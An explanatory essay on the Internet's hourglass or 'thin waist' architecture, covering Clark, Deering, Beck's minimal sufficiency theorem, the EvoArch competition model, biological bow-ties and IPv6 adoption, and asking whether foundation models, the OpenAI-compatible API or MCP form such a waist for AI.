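# The Internet's hourglass architecture and its application to foundation models

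## What the Internet's thin waist is and why it was kept simple

An hourglass architecture is a layered design in which many technologies at the bottom and many applications at the top meet in one narrow layer in the middle. Everything that passes between top and bottom goes through that layer, the thin waist. The Internet is the standard example. Its thin waist is the Internet Protocol (IP), which sits between mail, web pages and telephone calls above and copper, fibre and radio links below. Engineers have since looked for the same shape in other systems, and lately in artificial intelligence, where a great many products depend on a small number of large models. (Some neural networks contain "hourglass" layers, which compress data and then expand them again; they share only the name with the subject here.)

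### The problem that a shared layer solves

Suppose that 20 applications have to run over 15 kinds of network link. Without a shared layer, each application needs a separate adapter for each kind of link, which makes 20 × 15 = 300 adapters, and a sixteenth kind of link adds another 20. With one agreed layer in the middle, each application and each kind of link needs only one adapter to that layer, which makes 20 + 15 = 35, and a sixteenth kind of link adds only one more. *Interoperation, Open Interfaces, and Protocol Architecture* (David Clark, 1997) gives the general form, in which a shared layer between N applications and M technologies cuts the work from N × M to N + M.

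The reduction in adapters depends on everyone agreeing on the same layer. If k versions compete and everyone has to support all of them, the number of adapters becomes k × (N + M). With nine versions, the example needs 315 adapters, more than with no shared layer. Clark argued that programmers who face competing definitions of the middle layer end up, in the limit, no better off than if they dealt with each network directly.

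Clark calls such a layer the spanning layer. Everyone follows common standards at and above it, and software translates between it and the different networks below. For example, two people can exchange mail even if one's machine is on an Ethernet and the other's is on a token ring, an incompatible kind of local network. The mail program passes its text to the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), TCP passes it to IP, and software at the IP layer converts the result into whatever the local network requires. People can therefore tell whether two mail programs will work together without looking below IP.

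IP does little. It gives machines addresses in a worldwide scheme and forwards small packets of data between them on a "best-effort" basis, so packets may arrive damaged, out of order or not at all. *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas*, a post in the networking newsletter Systems Approach, describes global addressing and routing as the one problem IP solved. IP left reliable delivery, security, mobility and quality of service for others to handle later.

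TCP supplies the reliability. It runs on the two machines at the ends of a connection, where it numbers the data, checks it for damage, resends missing pieces and delivers everything in order. Applications that need this use TCP, but a live phone call can do without it because a late packet is as useless as a lost one.

The reasoning behind this division of labour is called the end-to-end argument, which Clark and two colleagues published in the early 1980s. Micah Beck's *On the Hourglass Model* (2016) paraphrases it as a rule that any function should go in the highest layer where it can be implemented correctly and completely. Checking for errors on each hop between routers misses errors that arise inside the routers, so the end machines have to check anyway. Beck adds that even TCP's check can miss errors, since some processing still takes place between that check and the application, so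 the end-to-end check reduces the probability of error without eliminating it.

Some functions have to be inside the network, and the US National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) identifies them by whether the end machines can correct a failure themselves. End machines can notice and repair the loss of a packet, but they can't undo a delay. Limits on delay therefore belong in the network's switches and routers, while reliable delivery can be handled above them. The committee thought it valuable to keep the number of functions in the shared layer as small as possible.

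### Where the picture came from

That 1994 report was probably also the first publication to depict the Internet as an hourglass. It discussed a planned "national information infrastructure" for the United States, and the committee put a "bearer service" at the narrow point. This service resembled IP, but the committee wanted it to let applications choose among several grades of delivery that differed in reliability, timeliness and bandwidth.

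The hourglass had rivals at the time. The telephone industry was promoting asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), a single network technology that some of its developers hoped would serve every need. Cable companies imagined hundreds of video channels. Clark described both plans as funnels. ATM is narrow at the bottom because everyone must adopt one technology, and a video-only network is narrow at the top because it supports one application. He favored the hourglass largely because nobody knew which applications would matter, and no network technology had ever suited everyone or stayed current for long.

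People disagree about how much the hourglass shape explains the Internet's victory. *How the Hourglass Won*, another Systems Approach post, by an engineer who worked on ATM in those years, credits the breadth at both ends. According to the post, ATM's claim to carry voice and video better was arguably true in 1994 but stopped mattering once links and routers became fast enough. John Day was unpersuaded, and argued in a comment under the post that a design can win and still be wrong, especially with enough money behind it. Day also says that the first drawing of the hourglass was a joke, a margarita glass that an IBM engineer sketched in October 1978 at a meeting on OSI, a competing set of network standards. In *Hourglass model question*, the historian Andrew Russell (2019) dates the margarita glass to 1979.

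Steve Deering of Cisco popularized the hourglass image. *Watching the Waist of the Protocol Hourglass* (Deering, 1998) gives separate reasons for three design choices that people tend to conflate. The internet layer exists to build a bigger network with global addresses and to shield the protocols above from changes below. It has only one protocol so that everything can interoperate through as few interfaces as possible. That protocol is narrow because one that assumes only the "least common network functionality" can run on the largest number of networks.

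Deering was worried about the waist getting thicker. Adding multicast (sending one packet to many receivers) or quality-of-service guarantees to IP requires more from every network underneath. The planned move from version 4 of IP to version 6 would double the number of service interfaces while both were in use, from 35 adapters to 70 in the example above. Deering's 2001 version of the talk, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets Internet standards, still had the slide on "Putting on Weight".

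The single waist was always a simplification. Clark wrote that real systems have several narrow points at once, and gave mail as an example, since mail gateways can pass messages between networks that do not run IP. In the mid-1990s, IP-level access reached about 86 countries and Internet mail about 168. People in countries with mail but no IP access could not use other Internet applications. The narrow point can also move. *The New Waist of the Hourglass*, a draft submitted to the IETF, observes that new applications now have to run on top of TCP or its simpler sibling UDP, because equipment in the network makes anything else undeployable on the public Internet. Many run one layer higher, over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

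### Beck's theorem

Deering's third answer was an intuition that a protocol which assumes little can run on many networks. Beck, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, turned it into a theorem, first in the 2016 draft and then in a final version in 2019.

The theorem is about specifications. A specification is a formal description of a layer: the operations it offers and the statements that hold for them. Specification A is *weaker* than specification B if every statement in A follows logically from B. In plain terms, A guarantees no more than B does. Now take any specification S as a candidate for the thin waist. Beck attaches two sets to it:

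- **pre(S)**, the possible implementations: every lower-layer specification on which some acceptable program can build S.
- **post(S)**, the possible applications: every higher-layer specification that some acceptable program can build on S.

These are the lower and upper bells of the hourglass. Both contain everything that *could* exist, whether or not anyone has built it. The theorem is then short. If A is weaker than B,

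pre(A) ⊇ pre(B) and post(A) ⊆ post(B).

A weaker specification has at least as many possible implementations as a stronger one, and at most as many possible applications. If specification B includes every guarantee of a weaker specification A, then any lower layer that can support B can also support A. A program that works on A relies only on A's guarantees, so it also works on B.

A weaker waist can be implemented in more ways but, if anything, supports fewer applications. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which a thin waist leads to many of both. Beck compares wanting both to wanting a see-saw with both ends in the air.

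Beck resolves this with *minimal sufficiency*. The designer first chooses a set N of applications that the system must support. A specification S is sufficient if post(S) contains all of N, and minimally sufficient if, in addition, no strictly weaker specification is sufficient. The designer then makes the waist as weak as possible while still supporting N. The result depends mostly on the choice of N, which the theorem doesn't address. Beck expects people to fight over that choice, because an application outside N may turn out to be impossible to build.

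*Exposed Buffer Architecture* (Beck, 2022) explains logical strength by comparing best-effort delivery (D) with complete, in-order delivery (O). O guarantees everything that D does and more, so D is weaker, and any network that can provide O can also provide D. A radio link that loses packets already provides D, but it needs extra mechanisms to provide O. Applications that need their data whole and in order, such as file transfer, can still run over D because TCP uses it to build such delivery on the end machines. If N consists of file transfer, mail and the web, then D and O are both sufficient, but only D can be minimally sufficient, because it is strictly weaker than O and supports the same applications.

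The theorem guarantees that D has at least as many implementations as O, but not that it has more. Whether it has more depends on which programs count as acceptable, which Beck does not specify. If the operator of the radio link may add software that resends and reorders packets, the link can implement O too. The objection to putting O at the waist is then practical, because every network would have to run that software and every application would have to wait for resent packets, even if it did not need them. Clark had this sort of problem in mind when he argued that a waist built on TCP's reliable delivery could not support real-time audio and video, since it sets no limit on delay.

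In *Minimal Sufficiency*, on BLOG@CACM, Beck accepts that the preference for weak specifications holds only generally, because specifications often omit performance and security. Many pairs of specifications cannot be ranked by weakness, because neither follows from the other. Weakness is also not the same as simplicity, since some very simple statements are logically strong.

The theorem leaves two further gaps for anyone who wants to apply it elsewhere. First, it does not explain why the Internet ended up with so many applications that its designers never foresaw. Beck says he believes this happened because they chose a few general, non-overlapping operations, which can generate more applications than the ones they had in mind. Second, the theorem does not prove that people will adopt a layer just because many networks could support it. For that step, Beck offers a design principle supported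 by examples rather than a proof.

Beck's 2022 paper proposes a waist with no global addresses and no assumption that any machine can reach any other. The layer above would build worldwide connections. If this design would work, IP is still too strong by Beck's own standard of minimal sufficiency, because it guarantees more reachability than the waist needs.

In the 2016 draft, Beck also warns that it is tempting to draw an hourglass and "label the thin waist with a favorite interface" without arguing that many applications and implementations will follow. One of his examples is the Grid, a system for sharing scientific computers, whose promoters advertised a thin waist like the Internet's. Its shared layer required every user and resource to have a certificate, obtainable only through a hierarchy of official authorities. Beck leaves open how much this requirement hurt adoption, but a waist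 without it would have been weaker, with more possible implementations.

### Why people compare foundation models with the waist

In 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and a large group of colleagues at Stanford University proposed the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined it as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. Their examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3, and CLIP, which links images with text. Developers had commonly trained a separate model for each task, but the group saw them converging on a few general models, a trend it called homogenization. An improvement to one of these models can benefit every application built on it, but those applications also all inherit its defects. On security, the group compared foundation models to operating systems and described them as a "single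 point of failure".

This suggests an hourglass, with chips, data and training methods at the bottom, many applications at the top, and a few shared things in between. Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf, co-designer of TCP/IP, made this comparison in their BLOG@CACM post *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (2025). They want AI to have a "lowest common denominator" through which models, agents and tools can work together, and they point out that no company or government owns TCP/IP, whereas a handful of large companies control AI. The post describes what AI should have, but it does not establish that AI already has a thin waist, or whether that waist would be the models, the interfaces to them or the protocols that connect them to tools.

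Beck's post, a reply to theirs, recommends minimal sufficiency to whoever designs the common layer. Perhaps nobody will design it. In EvoArch, Akhshabi and Dovrolis's model of competing protocols, an hourglass forms without anyone planning it.

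## How competition can produce a thin waist: the EvoArch model

Until the early 1990s, IP had several rivals at its own layer, including Novell's IPX and the older X.25. In *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (2011), Akhshabi and Dovrolis asked whether such competition is enough to produce an hourglass. Their model, EvoArch, records only which protocols use which others, and it tends to remove protocols that overlap with a more valuable rival. It does not include designers, standards committees, or any information about what each protocol does.

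### The rules

EvoArch models an architecture as a stack of L layers. Each item uses some of the items in the layer directly below, called its substrates, and serves some in the layer directly above, called its products. For example, TCP is a substrate of HTTP, and web browsers are products of HTTP.

Each new item gets its substrates at random. Every layer has a generality s, the probability that an item in the layer above uses a given item in this one. Generality falls with height. For example, almost everything needs a way to move bits between two points, but only mail programs need SMTP, a protocol for sending mail. In the standard ten-layer setup, s falls in equal steps from 0.9 at the bottom to 0 at the top.

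In EvoArch, each item in the top layer has a value of 1. The value of every other item is the sum of the values of its products, the items in the layer above that use it. Even an excellent protocol therefore has little value if few items use it.

Competition depends on overlap. Write P(u) for the set of u's products. Item u competes with item w in the same layer if it serves at least a fraction c of w's products:

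|P(u) ∩ P(w)| / |P(w)| ≥ c.

An item with competitors may "die", which means that the program deletes it. Let r be the item's value divided by the value of its strongest competitor. In each round, the probability of death is

exp(−z · r/(1 − r)) if r < 1, and 0 if r ≥ 1.

The parameter z sets how harsh the competition is, with lower values killing more items.

Suppose that protocol u serves 8 applications and w serves 4, of which 3 also use u. Each application has a value of 1, and the competition threshold c is 0.6. Since u serves 3/4 of w's applications, u competes with w. But w serves only 3/8 of u's applications, so it does not compete with u, and u is not at risk. For w, r = 4/8 = 0.5 and r/(1 − r) = 1, so w dies with probability exp(−1) = 0.37 per round if z = 1, and 0.74 if z = 0.3. At z = 1, w has about a 1% chance of surviving ten rounds if nothing else changes. If the two protocols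 shared only 2 applications, the overlap would be 2/4, which is below the threshold, and w would not be at risk even though its value is half of u's.

Deaths can spread upward. If w dies, its fourth application also dies unless that application has another substrate, while the three applications w shares with u survive because u still supports them.

Each round starts by adding new items. In the standard setup, they equal about 5% of the current total and go into randomly chosen layers. The program then works down from the top layer, connecting the new items, updating values and determining which items die.

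### Why the middle thins

Births are equally likely in every layer, so a layer stays narrow only if its items die more often. An item is likely to die only if it shares most of its products with a competitor of much higher value.

Near the bottom, almost every item is used by almost everything above it, so competing items share most of their products and have almost the same value. Near the top, items have few products and rarely share them. In the middle, items still often share products, and chance gives some items many more products than others. The variance in the number of products is greatest where generality is 50%.

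Akhshabi and Dovrolis also worked out a simplified version, in which the layers do not change and an item can compete only with the most-used item in its layer. With 50 items in each layer, c = 0.6 and z = 1, their formulas give roughly these figures:

| | Near the bottom (s = 0.9) | Middle (s = 0.5) | Near the top (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of an average item | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Products of the most-used item | 49 | 33 | 10 |
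| Chance that the most-used item competes with the average one | 100% | 88% | 5% |
| Average item's chance of death if it does | 0.001% | 4% | 37% |
| Average item's chance of death overall | 0.001% | 4% | 2% |

In relative terms, inequality is greatest near the top, where the most-used item has twice as many products as the average one. Items there still survive because they seldom overlap. The waist need not sit exactly where generality is 50%. Raising c mostly helps items in the upper layers survive, which moves the waist down.

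### What the simulations produced

The standard simulation began with 10 items in each of 10 layers and ran until there were 500 items, which usually took 100 to 150 rounds. Akhshabi and Dovrolis ran it 1,000 times.

The score H measures how closely a stack's shape matches an hourglass. Among all pairs of layers from the bottom to the waist, the share in which the higher layer is narrower is subtracted from the share in which it is wider. The same calculation is made for the layers from the waist to the top. H is half of the upper result minus the lower one, so a stack that narrows at every step up to the waist and widens at every step above it scores 1. Layer widths of 10, 6, 8, 2, 4, 7, 10, 12, 9 and 16, from bottom to top, score 0.74 because three pairs are out of order.

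The median H passed 0.8 within ten rounds and was close to 0.95 by round 100, with the waist usually at layer 6. Akhshabi and Dovrolis then varied all the parameters at once, including c, z, the number of layers and the birth rate. H was above 0.9 in 68% of these runs and above 0.75 in 90%. Some combinations produced two waists.

This is good evidence that the result does not depend on fine tuning, but it has two limits. H does not measure how narrow the waist is, so layers of 12, 11, 10, 11 and 12 items would score a perfect 1. Generality also fell with height in every run, because Akhshabi and Dovrolis varied only how it fell.

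To imitate the Internet, they searched for suitable settings by trial and error and settled on six layers, c of about 0.7, z of about 0.3 and 50% generality at the third layer. The waist then almost always formed at the third layer, where IP sits, and typically held fewer than three items. Competition is fierce at this setting, so an item worth 90% as much as its strongest competitor has a 7% chance of dying each round, and one worth 80% as much has a 30% chance. This z is also outside the range of 0.75 to 1.5 that they used when varying everything at once, so the 68% figure does not apply to this case.

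Akhshabi and Dovrolis used EvoArch to suggest how TCP/IP survived alongside a much more powerful telephone network. In the 1970s and 1980s, people used TCP/IP mostly for file transfer, mail and remote login, which telephone companies did not offer. Because the two networks' services overlapped so little, they were not competitors in the model's sense. TCP/IP took over voice and video only after it had grown.

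### Kernels, and why the best item may lose

The waist has the highest death rate, but it also produces evolutionary kernels, items that far outlast their competitors. In 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, the oldest item at layer 6 almost always lasted at least 50 rounds, and in about 40% of runs it was still alive at the end. Of the other items born in that layer, about 40% died within a round or two and 90% within 20.

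A kernel can still fall if the layer above it grows quickly. Each new item in that layer uses the kernel only with probability s, so many of the new items may use a challenger instead.

In practice, a strong incumbent may discourage people from building challengers. Akhshabi and Dovrolis modeled this in a variant where births in a layer fail more often when that layer's past death rate is higher. Few challengers then appear at the waist. Few new items appear just above it either, so a challenger has to share its products with the kernel. When they switched to this rule after round 20, the median kernel soon had all the value available to it and became practically impossible to replace, which is the model's version of ossification. They argue that IPv4 has extra protection because TCP and UDP dominate the layer above and leave little room for a new transport protocol that might use something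 else.

Another variant multiplied each item's value by a fixed quality between 0.8 and 1. "Quality" is used loosely here to cover both how well a protocol works and how widely people have deployed it. In about 30% of runs, the kernel at the waist came from the lower half of the quality range. The figure would be 50% if quality made no difference, so quality helps, but a lower-quality item can still win if it was, as Dovrolis put it in Georgia Tech's *Study Shows How the Internet's Architecture Got its Hourglass Shape* (2011), "created early and with just the right set of connections".

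Quality mattered much more in the lower layers, where competing nodes have nearly the same products and a small difference in quality can determine which survive. The extra deaths there made the lower half of the hourglass smaller than the upper half, as in the real Internet.

### A wider waist, and the case of IPv6

To help future networks avoid this kind of ossification, Akhshabi and Dovrolis recommended a waist with several protocols. Designers have little control over how harsh competition is, but they can keep the protocols from competing by giving each a different job. They can also make each layer's services more general, which moves the waist to a layer where more items survive. One such proposal would turn HTTP into a general way to deliver content.

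This advice conflicts with Deering's worry about a thickening waist. Deering counted the extra interfaces that a second protocol requires. EvoArch includes no penalty for these interfaces and gives two applications no benefit for sharing a substrate. The model can therefore show how to keep several protocols in use, but not whether doing so would justify the loss of interoperability.

In EvoArch, IPv6 loses to IPv4. Akhshabi and Dovrolis noted that IPv6 mostly offers more addresses, so it has at most the same products as IPv4. It also had little deployment in 2011, which lowers its quality in the model. They thought IPv6 would do better if it supported popular services that IPv4 could not, or if its backers presented it as a second protocol for those services instead of a replacement for IPv4.

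Fifteen years later, IPv6 is widely used but has not replaced IPv4. The share of Google's users who reach its services over IPv6 hit 50% for the first time in April 2026, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC estimates that 42% of Internet users worldwide can use IPv6, after weighting each economy by its number of users.

Other measures of IPv6 adoption also show a split. In China, 77% of Internet users were active on IPv6 in December 2025, but IPv6 carried only 35% of traffic in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026). Among 5.3 million website hosts surveyed in August 2026, 54% supported both IPv4 and IPv6 and 46% supported only IPv4, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. Much of the growth came from big hosting and cloud companies, which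 can provide IPv6 without the website's owner deciding to adopt it.

The slow spread of IPv6 fits EvoArch. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) likewise attributes it to a lack of new functions, since operators had to pay for a protocol that was no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4. It also gives causes that EvoArch leaves out. Address translation lets several devices share one IPv4 address, about seven on average in 2024. Content networks keep copies of popular services close to users, who find them by name, so having a unique address matters less. If the linear trend from 2020 to 2024 continued, full IPv6 capability would not arrive until late 2045.

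EvoArch is worse at explaining why IPv6 survived at all. IPv6 deployment was about 0.5% in 2012. If we use that share as a proxy for IPv6's value relative to IPv4, r is 0.005 and the chance of death at z = 1 is over 99% per round. Engineers kept working on IPv6 because they expected IPv4 addresses to run out, and EvoArch doesn't model expectations. It also assumes that everyone has the same costs, but APNIC points out that newer operators, such as Reliance Jio in India, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start, while older ones wanted a return on their IPv4 equipment.

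### Objections to the model

The paper caused an argument at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference. A co-chair of the committee that selected it wrote in a blog post, *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011), that it was easily the most widely discussed paper in the hallways. Critics thought building a model to produce a known answer was "bad science". The committee accepted the paper partly because it would start a debate.

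Akhshabi and Dovrolis end the extended version of their paper with their anonymous reviewers' criticisms and their own replies. One criticism was that they knew the answer in advance. They replied that they had looked for a small set of general principles, and that these led to results nobody had built in. That is a fair defense of the findings on kernels and quality, but not of the match with TCP/IP, because they chose the settings for that match to get the right shape.

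Another reviewer saw the model's disregard for what each layer does as both its main strength and its biggest failing. Akhshabi and Dovrolis answered that an hourglass can emerge without such details, and the simulations support that. Elsewhere they go further and write that, if protocols evolve by EvoArch's principles, practical details such as technological constraints are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the shape. The simulations can't show that these details are insufficient, because the model leaves them out.

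The most serious rival to EvoArch's account of the Internet is the simpler argument that IP provides global addresses and there is little reason to have two global addressing systems. Akhshabi and Dovrolis replied that this explains the single protocol at the network layer but not the wide layers above and below it. Another reviewer explained those layers by noting that radio, optical and other links suit different conditions, and that people want many different applications. Together, the two points explain the whole hourglass without competition between overlapping protocols. Akhshabi and Dovrolis considered the second point similar to their own model.

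In a comment on the blog post, Ibrahim Matta asked where the competition was if people had started with only IP, but IP did have rivals in the early 1990s. Azer Bestavros wanted to see the method explain other hourglasses, such as those in software, which is a harder request to meet.

### Narrow middles in biology

Biologists call the same shape a bow-tie. *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2015) lists many examples. Cells break down a large range of nutrients into 12 basic molecules and use those to build their proteins, fats and carbohydrates. In the eye, about 100 million light-sensitive cells feed about a million nerve fibres, which supply the many parts of the brain that detect colour, depth and movement. In the innate immune system, 10 receptors of one family and a few proteins behind them connect more than 1,000 microbial molecules to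 more than 500 genes. The immune system's narrow core helps it handle varied threats, but *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* also describes such cores as having critical weak points.

Friedlander and colleagues objected that EvoArch's shape follows directly from its assumption of falling generality. They accepted this assumption for technology but not for biology, and proposed that a narrow middle evolves when the task can be compressed.

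Suppose a cell has three inputs and three outputs. A 3 × 3 matrix describes how strongly each output should respond to each input. The matrix's rank is the number of linearly independent rows. If every output is a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs, the rank is 1, and a middle layer with a single item can calculate the sum and pass it on. If the outputs need three independent sums, the rank is 3, and a middle layer with fewer than three items would lose information.

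A bow-tie network can do a compressible task, but so can a network with a wide middle. Friedlander and colleagues therefore simulated populations of layered networks, favouring those whose behaviour came closest to a target matrix. Narrow waists evolved reliably when the target had less than full rank and mutations multiplied the strength of a link by a random number. Such mutations tend to weaken links, so unnecessary ones shrink toward zero.

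*Evolution of bow-tie architectures in biology*, a 2014 preprint by Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, reports that the waist was wider than the rank in about 20% of runs with multiplicative mutations and in 94% to 97% of runs with mutations that added a random number. The researchers also tried a nonlinear task with a four-pixel "retina", whose four outputs depended on only two features of the image. A waist of two items evolved in 75% of successful runs with multiplication and 45% with addition.

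The two explanations differ on how narrow the waist can become. For Friedlander and colleagues, it can't be narrower than the number of independent quantities the task requires. In EvoArch, the task sets no minimum, and strong enough competition can leave only one item at the waist.

Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024) challenged the biological explanation in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*. They reproduced the earlier result but found that it depends on the networks starting with weak links. When links started weak, a narrow middle appeared at least temporarily even if the task could not be compressed, and low rank only determined whether it lasted. Networks that started with strong links usually did not develop one, even at low rank. They concluded that bow-ties are a side effect of evolution and not an adaptation.

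Dovrolis also explored other mechanisms. In *Lexis*, Akhshabi and Dovrolis (2013) proposed a model in which designers build all the required applications at the lowest total cost by reusing intermediate parts. They thought this might suit engineered systems better than a strictly evolutionary model. In *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016) dropped the strict layers and suggested that hourglasses form because new modules tend to reuse existing ones of similar complexity. They found the shape, to varying degrees, in technological, natural and information systems. Evo-Lexis, the model in *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018), has neither fixed layers nor EvoArch's random choices, but it also produces hourglasses under some conditions, through cost savings.

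## Which part of the AI stack fits, and how narrow it is

A part of the AI stack is a thin waist in Beck's sense only if it is a specification that others can implement and that applications cannot bypass. The candidates are the models, the interface programs use to send requests to models, and the protocol that connects models to tools.

### The models

The case for foundation models as the AI stack's thin waist rests on homogenization. For that reason, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compares the models to societal infrastructure. Calling them a thin waist is an inference from applications' dependence on them.

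IP is a published document, and anyone can write software that follows it. A model is a set of trained numbers, usually owned by one company. No document states how it will respond to every request, so a competitor can't write a second implementation of it and can only train another model, which will respond differently. In Beck's terms, there is no specification S, so there is no set of possible implementations to compare.

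Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come closer. Many companies can run the same model on different chips. But these companies are running copies of one product, and they depend on its developer for the next version.

### The OpenAI-compatible API

An API, or application programming interface, is the fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Many companies now accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its own models. In *OpenAI API Is the New IPv4*, the computer scientist Junchen Jiang argues that this format is becoming the narrow waist of AI.

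In Jiang's account, applications that combine many calls to models sit above the interface, and programs that schedule requests, store intermediate results and run the models on hardware sit below it. GPT, Claude and Gemini support some version of the interface, as do hosting companies such as Together and open-source programs such as vLLM. A developer can therefore write an application once and change suppliers later. Suppliers can rework everything below the interface without breaking the application.

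Jiang thinks the interface has also become rigid, like IPv4. Suppose an application asks 20 questions about the same long contract. The shared format gives it no way to indicate that the contract will stay the same, so the server has to work out which results it can reuse. The format also can't indicate that one request depends on another, or that a user would accept a slower answer for a lower price. A supplier can add such hints, but an application that relies on them becomes less portable. Jiang contrasts this with Parrot, a research system that receives the whole application as a graph of dependent calls and can schedule them together. According to Jiang, the gains are large multiples, but the post gives no measurements.

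The post appeared on the blog of LMCache, a program that stores and reuses intermediate results. Jiang co-founded Tensormesh, which supports LMCache and stands to gain if customers see reuse as the bottleneck.

OpenAI's API fits Beck's definition better than the models do, because competitors can implement it. But it is not the only interface, since Anthropic and Google offer their own. OpenAI also owns it, and a reader commented under Jiang's post that only OpenAI can change the format with any chance that others will follow.

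The API differs most from IP in what applications can build on top of it. The API guarantees the form of a reply but not its quality, so even a very poor model can comply with it perfectly, which helps explain why so many suppliers support it. IP's guarantees are weak too, but TCP can build reliable delivery on top of them. Checking a model's answer and asking again helps when answers are easy to check, but it can't generally turn a weak model into a strong one. Most applications therefore depend on the model's quality, which the specification leaves out, so changing suppliers can break the product even when the code is easy to change.

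### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An application requests a list of tools from an MCP server and passes their descriptions to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application sends the call to the server.

MCP reduces the number of adapters needed between models and tools, as Li, Song and colleagues explain in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026). Clark described the same reduction for networks. *Agentic Systems*, a textbook chapter hosted by the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls MCP "the agentic thin waist". *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) more cautiously calls it the industry's "current proxy for a narrow waist".

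MCP is a specification with many independent implementations. Its ownership is also somewhat neutral, since Anthropic contributed it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. But it covers only part of the stack. Requests to the model do not pass through it, and *Agentic Systems* notes that it does not standardize an agent's memory or communication between agents. Even tool use does not always go through MCP, since coding agents such as Claude Code have built-in tools for editing files and running commands.

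MCP's reach is also smaller than its popularity suggests. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP, four times the number at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Li and colleagues, many of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, counted on the order of 10,000 MCP servers in a community registry. An earlier survey had found valid descriptions of 1,275,568 ordinary web APIs, and agents can't call most of these through MCP unless someone translates them. Alibaba developed a gateway to do this translation.

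### Has MCP ossified?

The July 2026 revision of MCP is a good test because it changed the core of the protocol. Under the old design, a client and server could open a session, and later requests had to reach the copy of the server that stored it. This was awkward for large operators, which run many copies and want to send each request to whichever is free. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement, says the new version drops sessions. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy can answer it. If an application needs continuity, the server can give it a label to send back with later requests.

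In one respect this is what Beck would recommend, because more kinds of server can implement a protocol that doesn't require them to remember sessions. The maintainers also moved support for long-running tasks out of the core and into an optional extension, which Deering would have approved of. But they added requirements too, including stricter authorization checks and new headers on requests sent over the web. Each version has requirements the other lacks, so Beck's theorem doesn't rank the two versions.

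The maintainers made these breaking changes only 20 months after launch, and the main software kits supported them on the day of release. Cloud companies and toolmakers followed within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls the revision the protocol's largest since launch. McCaffrey works at Microsoft and helps maintain MCP, and the foundation hosts it, so both have reason to present the change as a success. Even allowing for that, nobody could make breaking changes to IP today and have them adopted this quickly.

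Announcing support for a new version is easier than retiring an old one. MCP had already gone through four versions in 13 months, and Li and colleagues describe the incompatible deployments that resulted. On one commercial platform with 184 servers, only a small fraction supported both the old and new ways of carrying messages. Over half of publicly available clients supported only the old one. The July revision deprecated that method but gave users a year to leave it, and the project now promises at least 12 months between deprecating any feature and removing it. The project's ability to retire old versions therefore won't be tested until mid-2027 or later. Gateways like Alibaba's could make retirement harder because they let people keep old versions running, much as address translation helped people stay on IPv4.

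### An hourglass made of companies

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, extend the idea from software to business. They expect large companies in fast-changing fields to give way to an hourglass structure, with personalized interfaces at the top, a thin protocol such as MCP in the middle and a market of small, specialized AI agents at the bottom. Both are founders of Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

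Their argument is about costs. A shared protocol cuts the number of connections between providers, but somebody still has to check the work. For a task that involves k providers, they write the cost of checking as

b·k^γ + d·q·k².

The first term covers checks on each provider separately. If people can reuse these checks across tasks, γ is below 1 and the term grows more slowly than k. The second term covers checks that providers' results agree with one another, and q is the fraction of providers that must agree. The constants b and d scale the two terms. Klein and Wieczorek conclude that the hourglass is stable if γ < 1 and q stays low. They expect this in research and content work, but not in bank settlement, where records have to match exactly.

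The condition on q is much stricter than it sounds. Let b = d = 1, γ = 0.5 and q = 0.1. With 10 providers, the cost is about 3.2 + 10 = 13.2. With 20, it is about 4.5 + 40 = 44.5. Doubling the number of providers more than triples the cost, even though only a tenth of them have to agree. For any fixed q above zero, the second term eventually dominates, so the total can't keep growing more slowly than k, as the paper's central claim requires. The hourglass stays stable only if tasks involve few providers or q falls as tasks get larger.

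Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assumed γ < 1 rather than derived it, and they leave tests to future work. They cite EvoArch as a precedent, but their mechanism is closer to Clark's reduction in the number of adapters, which is not part of EvoArch.

### What EvoArch implies for the models

EvoArch requires only a record of what uses what, not a specification, so it can be tried on the models even though they do poorly on Beck's test. Chips would be in the layer below the models and applications in the layer above.

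EvoArch's definition of competition requires shared products, which is a problem when applying it to AI models. If 60 applications use only model A and 40 use only model B, the overlap is zero, so EvoArch would not count A and B as competitors, even though their developers compete for the same customers. To make EvoArch fit, we have to count the applications that *could* use each model. General-purpose models then overlap almost completely, so competition should be severe, and differences in quality should decide which ones survive, as they did in EvoArch's lower layers. If competition is harsh enough, a few models would remain and one might become an evolutionary kernel.

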